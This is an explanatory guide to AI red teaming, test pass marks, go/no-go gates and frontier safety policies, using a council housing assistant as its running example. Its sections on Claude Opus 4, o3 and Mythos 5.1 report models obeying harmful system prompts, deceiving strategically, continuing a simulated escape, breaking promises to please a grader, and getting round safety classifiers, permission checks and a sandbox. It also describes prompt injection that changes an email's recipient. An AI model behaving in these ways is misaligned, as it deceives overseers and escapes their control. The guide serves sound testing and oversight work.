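Removing a permission also has drawbacks. Tenants have an extra button to press, and some will press it without reading. The restriction works only if code outside the model enforces it, because a hidden instruction may override a line in the model's instructions that forbids emailing strangers. Limiting emails to a fixed recipient is also more disruptive after launch, because tenants may by then rely on the tool to copy in a relative or an advice charity.

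### What Microsoft's testers found

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including models and applications built around them. It looks for safety and security faults, and its testers sometimes act as ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. The red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the fixes.

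Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases. They don't count the faults of each type, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does:

- A model that accepts images and text was much easier to get round through images.
- Testers connected a language model to speech tools and built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scammer.
- A chatbot talked with testers posing as people in distress, including some who spoke of self-harm.
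- Testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand to look for stereotypes.
- A video-processing application used an outdated component through which an attacker could have reached internal systems.

The paper traces the first four faults to the model's safety training or to bias, and the last to ordinary software. It describes a repair only for the video application. The product team made a local fix by installing a secure version of the component, and a small architectural change by moving it into an isolated environment with no access to network resources. The isolation offers some protection if someone finds another vulnerability in the component.

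Findings about a model's behaviour are harder to resolve. A developer can usually reproduce and explain a conventional vulnerability, and can check that the new version has removed it. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the testers may not know how often it would do so, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. They may also disagree about whether the answer was harmful. In the chatbot case, the red team was still working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable answers from risky ones.

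Microsoft addresses faults like these through "break-fix cycles", in which testers attack the system, developers repair it, and the testers attack again. It developed its Phi-3 language models this way. A single round is not enough, partly because a repair can create new risks. Grzelak and colleagues report that Google may also use red-team findings to create new rules for detecting attacks, and that it uses them when designing later versions of the product.

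A fault absent from one model may appear in the next. Microsoft's testers found that the larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions better, which made them more useful but may also have made them easier to manipulate. If the council moves to a stronger model, attacks that failed on the old one are worth retrying.

### How two government institutes tested OpenAI's products

In 2025 two public bodies tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security vulnerabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and in the GPT-5 model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of both projects.

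Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's experts understand its architecture, and they attacked the product after its release. They found two new vulnerabilities. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The experts first thought that OpenAI's protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they built a demonstration attack that combined conventional software flaws with a weakness in the AI agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

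A team that ranked each flaw separately might have given both low priority. CAISI found the flaws after the product had launched, so early access had not been enough to expose them.

UK AISI began in May, about two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three months before that of GPT-5. It had much deeper access than a customer:

- prototypes of the safeguards and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
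- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some of the safeguards removed
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- configurations with selected protections switched off, so that testers could attack one part at a time

The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. UK AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to engineering changes in the product, changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and further training of the classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it exposed configuration faults that a test of the model alone would have missed. Through these faults, harmful material could enter or leave without triggering moderation.

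According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. Near the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to defeat it across many requests. They set off so many warnings while developing these techniques that a real attacker would probably have been banned. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, so some of their findings would have been much harder for an outsider to reproduce.

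OpenAI wrote this account of its own product and gave no before-and-after success rates. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, separately says that the work identified security issues and cites the "concrete security improvements" that OpenAI and Anthropic described. This is good evidence that repeated testing can find and remove specific faults, but weaker evidence of how many remained.

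### What went wrong with early versions of Claude Opus 4

Companies can let outsiders test a model before finishing its training. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early snapshots since GPT-4. In September 2026, METR (2026) assessed an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, almost seven weeks before publishing its summary. METR believed the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Although a jump in ability is not a fault, it can call for stronger safeguards, which take time to build.

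Anthropic provides the most detailed public account of faults in snapshots. It tested Claude Opus 4 continuously during post-training in 2025 and found that early snapshots obeyed harmful instructions in the system prompt, which is the text a developer gives a model before the user types anything. In one simulation, the system prompt told the model to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, and the model searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. When a system prompt told early snapshots to help sell sham medical products, they complied almost every time.

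Anthropic investigated and found that it had accidentally left out the only post-training dataset containing harmful system prompts. It restored the data but did not think the omission was the only cause. The repair took several rounds and several kinds of change to the training. The final model very rarely followed such prompts, and when it did, the user had generally also written part of the model's answer.

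Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot that still had this fault. It found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot even inside the company. Anthropic thought the fault with system prompts explained most but not all of the result. Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, but inferred from its own similar tests that the final model behaved roughly like other deployed models. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have given stronger evidence that the fault had been fixed.

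Another fault came from pretraining. The data included about 150,000 transcripts that Anthropic had published from an experiment on deceptive AI, but the transcripts lacked the prompts that explained the fictional setting. An early snapshot sometimes treated details of the fiction as facts about itself. Anthropic trained the model on better responses to the same prompts, which removed most of the behaviour. The company could no longer use evaluations based on that experiment to test Opus 4 reliably. It began adding markers to its published transcripts so that developers can filter them out of training data.

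Testers also told the model, in a fictional scenario, that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, and it generally continued the escape. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic accepted the remaining risk because the model generally avoided starting an escape, and because the company believed its security could stop a model of that ability.

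### A fault that grows during training

The Opus 4 snapshots became safer as Anthropic retrained them. Training can also make a fault worse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested four snapshots from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capability and included no safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it thought its grader, the program that scores its work, would reward. Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed:

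1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second collection described the reverse.
2. They trained one copy of a snapshot on each collection.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete the task only by breaking the promise.
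4. They compared how often the two copies broke it, over about 300 trials each.

| Snapshot | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. When both snapshots believed that honesty earned the reward (second column), the late one kept its promise more often. Tests that made this belief likely could therefore have misled a team by showing honesty improve from one snapshot to the next.

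Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap in a second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. They also taught the snapshots harmless preferences about coding style and measured the results on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

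The method has limits, partly because training on the documents affects the model in other ways. In the early snapshot, both versions of the story pushed the rate of broken promises well below its original level. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but gave mixed results for the one trained to please users. These o3 snapshots also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the version OpenAI released.

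There is also no obvious fix. If developers penalise dishonest answers, the model may learn to value honesty, or it may learn that this grader checks for honesty, and both would earn the same score. A company that measured the gap at each snapshot would at least see when it starts to widen, while the company can still change how it scores the model's work. Models that notice they are being tested create a related problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

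More recent models also sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the rules. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, while monitoring staff use, it had caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to complete the user's task and did not seem to be pursuing a goal of its own. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At that rate, a test with 200 trials would have less than a 2% chance of including one.

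An external testing partner also saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Such an incident calls for repairs to both the sandbox and the model, because fixing one weakness in the sandbox does not change the model's tendency to exploit others.

### Faults outside the model

Red teaming drew criticism even as companies and governments promoted it. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, thought it could be valuable but warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argued that most testers look for flaws in the model and neglect the people, software and organisation around it. Red teaming began in the military as a way to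 challenge a plan, but companies now mostly use it to attack something they have already built.

They propose testing at two levels. "Micro-level" red teaming probes the model for its limits, unexpected behaviour and risks. "Macro-level" red teaming questions the whole project at seven stages. For the housing assistant, it might include these questions:

| Stage | Question for the council |
|---|---|
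| Inception | Do tenants need an AI assistant, or would clearer web pages help them more? |
| Design | What will advisers do if they come to trust the assistant too much? |
| Data | Which tenants are missing from last year's enquiries because they never contacted the council? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with an outside software library that the assistant uses? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, can tenants still get basic help? |
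| Maintenance | Would staff notice if the advice became slightly worse each month? |
| Retirement | What happens to the stored conversations, and who will know which faults to avoid next time? |

Testers should consider how people will use a system when choosing what to try on the model, and should reassess the whole system when they find a new flaw in the model. Majumdar and colleagues also want standard forms and coordination centres for reporting flaws, since many products may use the same flawed model. Their other recommendations include combining red teaming with ordinary testing, studying how agents affect one another, and watching for changes in behaviour after launch.

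The complaint is only partly fair to the larger testing teams. Microsoft's red team says that attacks on whole systems often work best, and UK AISI found configuration faults by testing OpenAI's product from end to end. Grzelak and colleagues explain that such tests are needed because parts that pass separately can still interact to create a vulnerability. The complaint is stronger for the inception stage, because Microsoft's five cases and the institutes' reports all concern products that somebody had already decided to build.

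No one has yet tried the whole proposal. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that it would require changes in how organisations work, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI, and that much of the necessary software does not exist. A small team could hardly run a separate exercise at all seven stages, but it could invite someone with no stake in the project to question the plan at the first hazard analysis. If a housing adviser pointed out there that tenants facing eviction usually want to speak to a person, the council might limit the assistant to repairs and general questions before anyone wrote any code.

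## How does a test result become a go or no-go decision?

Teams turn findings into decisions at gates. A gate is a point where work may continue only if it meets stated conditions. For the council, one gate comes at the end of the private beta, before the assistant and its email tool open to every tenant. The team can prepare for it in six steps:

1. State the claim. A test can support "the assistant gives tenants the right deadline for answering an eviction notice". No test can support "the assistant is safe".
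2. Fix the pass mark, the result that will count as good enough, before anyone runs the test.
3. Rate the severity of each finding by the harm it could do.
4. Fix what the team can fix, and test again.
5. Write down the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fixes and safeguards.
6. Ask a named person to accept that risk or refuse it.

### Why the pass mark comes first

Suppose the team tests without first agreeing on a pass mark, and the assistant gets 97% of deadlines right. The product owner thinks this is good, because tenants who ring the council often give up before anyone answers. The lawyer thinks it is bad, because at 1,000 questions a month, 30 tenants would get a wrong deadline. Both have a point, so they have to negotiate. The council has already announced a launch date, so a delay would certainly cause problems for the people in the meeting, while the wrong deadlines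 are only a forecast and would affect tenants who aren't there. The team will probably set the pass mark at about 97%, which the assistant has already reached.

Setting target values during planning, as in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, avoids this. OpenAI does something similar for its most capable models. Its policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), relies on "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. A score above the threshold leads to a closer review but does not determine the decision by itself.

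A pass mark can also be wrong. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance in October 2024, because they could miss new risks or require more caution than the danger justified. Staff now have to argue from the best evidence available that a model is safe enough, which leaves more to judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

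A team can correct its pass marks without abandoning them. It should make the change before the next round of tests, write down the reason, and get approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

### Rating, fixing and retesting

The council could use three levels of severity:

| Severity | Meaning | Example | Effect at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm that nobody can reverse in time | The tool emails a tenant's new address to a violent former partner | One case stops the release |
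| Major | Serious harm that a safeguard would usually catch | The assistant gives 28 days instead of 14, above a link to the official page with the right deadline | The error rate must be below the agreed limit |
| Minor | Inconvenience | A reply is clumsy or too long | The finding goes into the backlog |

A blocking test stops a release if the system fails it. The council needs only a few, because a team with 50 will soon be looking for exceptions.

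A fault's severity rating should depend on the harm it causes, regardless of how often it occurs or how much work it takes to fix. A developer who expects to spend three weeks fixing a fault may sincerely come to see it as minor, so someone else should rate it. In the housing project, that could be the lawyer or an experienced adviser.

After a repair, the team reruns the case that failed, some new cases of the same kind and the ordinary test suite. The new cases show whether the developer has fixed the fault itself or only the case that failed. Boban wants teams to resolve every critical issue before release or find an acceptable workaround. A workaround needs its own test. For example, if the council decides that advisers will approve every email, a tester can put ten emails with wrong recipients into the queue and count how many the advisers stop.

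### Accepting what remains

Suppose version 1.5 of the assistant answers 300 different eviction questions without an error. The record for the gate might read as follows:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Tenants who ask about an eviction notice get the right deadline |
| Evidence | Version 1.5 gave no wrong deadlines in 300 questions |
| Residual risk | The error rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 10 tenants a month |
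| Safeguards | A link to the official page under every answer; advisers read 50 conversations a week |
| Acceptance ends if | The model, instructions or official pages change, or advisers confirm two wrong deadlines in a month |
| Decision | Accepted until 30 June by the head of housing |

The record names one person because six people who approve a report jointly may each assume that another has read it. That person also needs the authority to refuse approval. Boban gives the go or no-go decision to governance boards and to senior responsible owners, the officials who answer for a project. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) similarly requires risk owners to judge throughout a system's life whether the evidence for it is adequate. Their confidence must match how heavily people will rely on the system. If an AI component carries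 a major risk, the ministry also wants the project to record why it chose AI over existing technology and to have that record agreed at the appropriate level.

The entry on when acceptance ends matters because an acceptance without written conditions tends to stay in force until an accident happens. OpenAI has a similar practice. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, staff write down why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

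### The four outcomes

The head of housing can choose among four outcomes:

- Go. The assistant met every pass mark, and she accepts the residual risk.
- Conditional go. The deadlines are right, but the email tool has had little use, so it opens to 100 tenants and advisers approve each message.
- Delay. Testers found that a hidden instruction can change an email's recipient. The developers know how to fix this and need three weeks.
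- Stop. After two redesigns the assistant still invents deadlines, and advisers would have to check every answer. The council ends the project, or limits it to repairs.

The recommendations in Boban's test report cover only the first three. A team that hasn't agreed on grounds for stopping may delay indefinitely, because each further delay looks like a smaller loss than giving up.

A conditional go is the easiest outcome to abuse, so each condition needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence if nobody meets it. Building the condition into the software is safer still. If the code limits the email tool to 100 accounts, the council has to make a new decision before it can add more.

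### How much a clean result proves

The 1% in the council's record comes from the same calculation that gave a limit of about 1.5% for 200 correct answers. If a system completes a large number of runs n without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A team that wants to claim an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence needs about 3,000 runs without an error.

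The runs have to be independent. If the team asks 30 questions ten times each, it also gets 300 answers. But an assistant that answers a question correctly once will probably do so again, so the other nine answers add little to the first. In the worst case the team has only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

A pass mark of zero errors has another drawback, which is that good systems often fail it. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% is much better than the council's 1% limit, yet it has a 45% chance of making at least one error in 300 questions. A larger test can allow a few errors and still support the same claim:

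| Pass mark | Chance of passing if the true error rate is 0.2% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 questions | 55% | 5% |
| At most 4 errors in 1,000 questions | 95% | 3% |

With the smaller test, the council would send a good assistant back for repair almost half the time. The developers would find nothing wrong, and someone would suggest repeating the test until the assistant passed. Asking the extra 700 questions may take less work than settling that dispute.

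### Comparing two versions

Teams also need to know whether a new version is worse than the last one. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, so if the failure rate hasn't changed, the comparison will wrongly show a difference, in either direction, one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the rates really differ by this much, the comparison will detect the difference four times in five. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 runs per version.

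| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 10% | about 140 |
| 2% | 20% | about 50 |

The number of questions needed to detect a difference between two versions grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Asking both versions the same questions usually reduces the number somewhat, since a hard question is then hard for both.

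These figures suggest that the team should use small suites to catch large regressions quickly and save large samples for gates. The 60 legal questions that the council runs after every change can reveal a large regression, such as a new instruction that makes the assistant misread one notice in five. They can't reliably reveal a doubling from 2% to 4%, because the old version would make about one error in 60 questions and the new version about two, and a developer can learn almost nothing from that difference. Comparing two versions on 1,140 questions each produces 2,280 answers, which would take the lawyer 38 hours to mark at one a minute.

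### False alarms

A full suite contains many checks, and each can raise a false alarm. Suppose the council runs 20 independent checks at the 5% level on a version that is no worse than the last. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Developers who see alarms at most releases and rarely find a cause will begin to ignore them.

The team can reduce false alarms by retesting each alarm on fresh cases. A check that raises a false alarm 5% of the time will raise two in a row only 0.25% of the time. Across 20 checks, retesting cuts the chance of acting on at least one false alarm from 64% to about 5%. The cases have to be new because the alarm may have come from a few unusual questions in the old set, which would trigger it again. Fresh cases also help if developers have tuned the assistant to the old ones.

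Retesting can also lead a team to dismiss a real problem. If each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real regression, both rounds will detect it only 64% of the time. The second test should therefore be larger than the first.

This procedure suits alarms about rates, such as a rise in wrong deadlines, but not critical findings. If the assistant emailed a stranger during a test, it is capable of doing so even if 50 reruns are clean.

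### Rare failures and persistent attackers

An attack that works 1% of the time may be a more serious fault than it looks, because an attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A red teamer who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work.

The pass mark for a security test should therefore be based on how many tries an attacker can make. Suppose the council wants an attacker with 100 tries to have at most a 5% chance of success. Each try can then have at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. By the rule of three, the team would need nearly 6,000 attempts with no successes to show this, and the result would cover only that attack. It is usually easier to limit the damage by design, for example by having ordinary code choose the recipient of every email.

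### Why an overall score misleads

Averaging test results gives managers the single number they like, but it lets good results compensate for bad ones. Suppose version 1.5 fails six of 300 tests, all because its replies are too long, and scores 98%. Version 1.6 gives shorter replies and scores 99.7%, but in the one test it fails, it sends a tenant's address to the wrong person. A manager who chose by score would release version 1.6, even though its one failure is more serious than the six long replies.

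Giving some failures more weight does not solve the problem. If the team counts the leak as ten failures, version 1.6 scores about 97% and now ranks second, but it would still pass a 95% threshold. In a large enough test suite, any fixed weight has a negligible effect on the score.

Boban suggests a scorecard with a separate result for each quality. In his example, the system passes on accuracy, speed and reliability, but the security line lists two vulnerabilities, one of which lets an attacker send commands to the database. A reader sees at once that the system isn't ready. The council can do the same by giving each claim its own pass mark and naming every critical finding on the first page of the report.

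### Gates for the most capable models

AI companies follow a similar procedure for catastrophic risks. Their frontier safety frameworks are published policies that list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Twelve companies had such a policy according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. The common elements METR identified include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

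These gates usually involve deciding whether the model has reached a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI produces a document for each decision. Automated tests come first, and staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research, such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. If the model has crossed it, a Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

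OpenAI has two levels of threshold. A model with a High capability makes a known route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A Critical capability opens a route with no precedent, so OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. It promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. "Severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower bar, which includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses.

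A company also needs a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The promised halt was partial, as OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls but allowed work that met them to continue.

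The episode also exposed a gap in the policy, which mostly sets conditions for release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged these safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

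Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff first assess the inherent risk, which is the risk without safeguards. They then add safeguards, assess the residual risk and decide whether to accept it. The company sets "alert thresholds" below its critical capability levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. At a critical level, the assessment must include a safety case.

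The three companies' current policies differ most in what they require before release:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
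| Release | At least its present protections against chemical and biological misuse; a published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | Sufficient safeguards at High or above | Acceptance of the residual risk |
| Internal use | A published analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in use poses significantly greater risks | For High cybersecurity ability, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use | Acceptance of the residual risk for high-risk uses, for AI research and misalignment only |
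| Further training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Security controls at High; safeguards at Critical, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Adequate security for the model's weights |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they measure it differently. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's highest level is a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

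Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, to two years' progress in one, that is plausibly due to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 each year, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81 in a year to reach the threshold. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July 2026. The July version makes clear that steady overall progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may well be improvements, but when a company redefines a threshold while finding it harder to rule out that it has been crossed, readers have reason to suspect that its results influenced the wording.

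### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, contained the clearest gate of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

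On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. The new policy separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list has the stricter standard, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and Anthropic says that it cannot commit to meeting this standard alone. It now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a model that has reached its threshold for automated research:

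- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

The company may still pause in other cases, as it made explicit in April. In the July policy, it says it would "strongly consider" such a pause.

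Anthropic reasons that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported an executive's view that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped trusting such promises from any AI company.

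The argument about competitors is reasonable up to a point, but Anthropic concedes that the situation described in it had not yet arisen. The old promise was also useful because Anthropic made it before knowing what it would have to give up to keep it. Under the new policy, the company will consider pausing when a model is nearly ready and rivals are close behind. The council's meeting turned into a negotiation at the same stage.

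In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must acknowledge significant risks even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The company has to get outside review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management, requests it, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Readers can examine the company's reasoning in these reports, but they have no fixed standard to compare it with.

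The other two companies also consider competitors. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind may treat the weak safeguards on other public models as a sign that its own release adds little risk, and it doesn't have to announce this. If several companies reason this way, each can lower its protections in response to the others.

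### Who can say no

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (who oversees the policy) make the final decision together, then inform the board and the trust. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the trust must both approve it, so the most contestable argument is judged by people who don't run the company day to day.

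OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. The decision also depends on the staff who gather the evidence, and their status is unclear. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

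Google DeepMind's policy describes legal, compliance and safety reviews with an escalation procedure, but it does not identify the people who accept a residual risk. An outsider cannot tell who would have to refuse a release, or whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

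## How did test findings change two public-sector projects?

The UK government tested an AI assistant for more than two and a half years before opening it to everyone who uses its mobile app. Amsterdam's city government spent about four years on a model for screening welfare applications and abandoned it after a pilot of a few months. Both teams tested in stages and changed their systems in response to the results.

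### GOV.UK Chat's first tests

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government services. Like the invented housing assistant, it searches official pages, in this case on the GOV.UK website, and uses a language model to write an answer from what it finds. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, built the first prototype in July 2023.

Government Digital Service (GDS) ran its first generative AI experiment in five phases of about two weeks each and chose its next step after each one, according to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three phases were internal. Colleagues from across government tried to break the system, and the team added safeguards against the attacks that worked. A dozen users then tried it, and after good results GDS invited 1,000 people to a private pilot.

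Nearly 70% of the 157 people who answered a survey found the responses useful. But experts who checked a sample of answers found that accuracy fell short of what a site like GOV.UK needs, and that in a few cases the model presented invented information as fact. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, which internal testers could hardly have discovered by themselves.

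GDS responded by improving the system and planning another pilot. It had not compared the assistant directly with the website's ordinary search, so it could not yet say whether people were better off using the assistant.

### Six criteria and one rule

To decide whether a change was an improvement, the team set six criteria, which Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists:

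- groundedness: the answer follows the GOV.UK pages that the search found
- relevance and answer rate: the system answers the question, and correctly handles questions outside its scope
- factual accuracy: every fact matches GOV.UK
- factual completeness: the answer includes all the necessary details
- reliability: performance and answers are consistent
- reputational safety: the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low

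Each change had to aim to improve at least one of these without harming the others. For example, if a developer tells the model to answer only when it is certain, accuracy will probably rise, but more people will get no answer. A team that looked only at accuracy would keep this change, even though it breaks the rule.

The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because each of the six criteria can raise a false alarm. The team can also make the system worse in ways the criteria don't cover, such as speed. The more powerful models that helped improve the answers were also slower.

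The team measured most changes automatically, using a language model to judge how well new answers to a set of questions matched ideal ones. Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes how experts at HMRC, the UK's tax authority, also scored answers for accuracy as the system developed. Red teamers came from the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and from UK AISI, the institute that also tested OpenAI's products.

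Several findings led to changes in design:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Some pages were too long for the model to use | Software splits each page into sections under its headings |
| Some questions had no answer on GOV.UK, and people needed sending elsewhere | Question routing: a model sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions, and picks a suitable kind of response |
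| Users phrased questions too vaguely for a confident answer | The assistant asks a clarifying question |
| Testers could provoke inappropriate output | One guardrail blocks unsuitable questions, and another checks each answer before the user sees it |
| Users placed too much trust in the GOV.UK name | An introduction warns of errors, and every answer links to its sources |

GDS avoids fixes that only correct the answer to one question, because the assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages and such a fix would leave the answers to similar questions wrong.

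### What the public pilots added

The first large pilot began in November 2024 on selected business pages of the website. It drew 10,136 users, who asked 23,838 questions. In October 2025, 641 people tried the assistant inside the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the main results of both.

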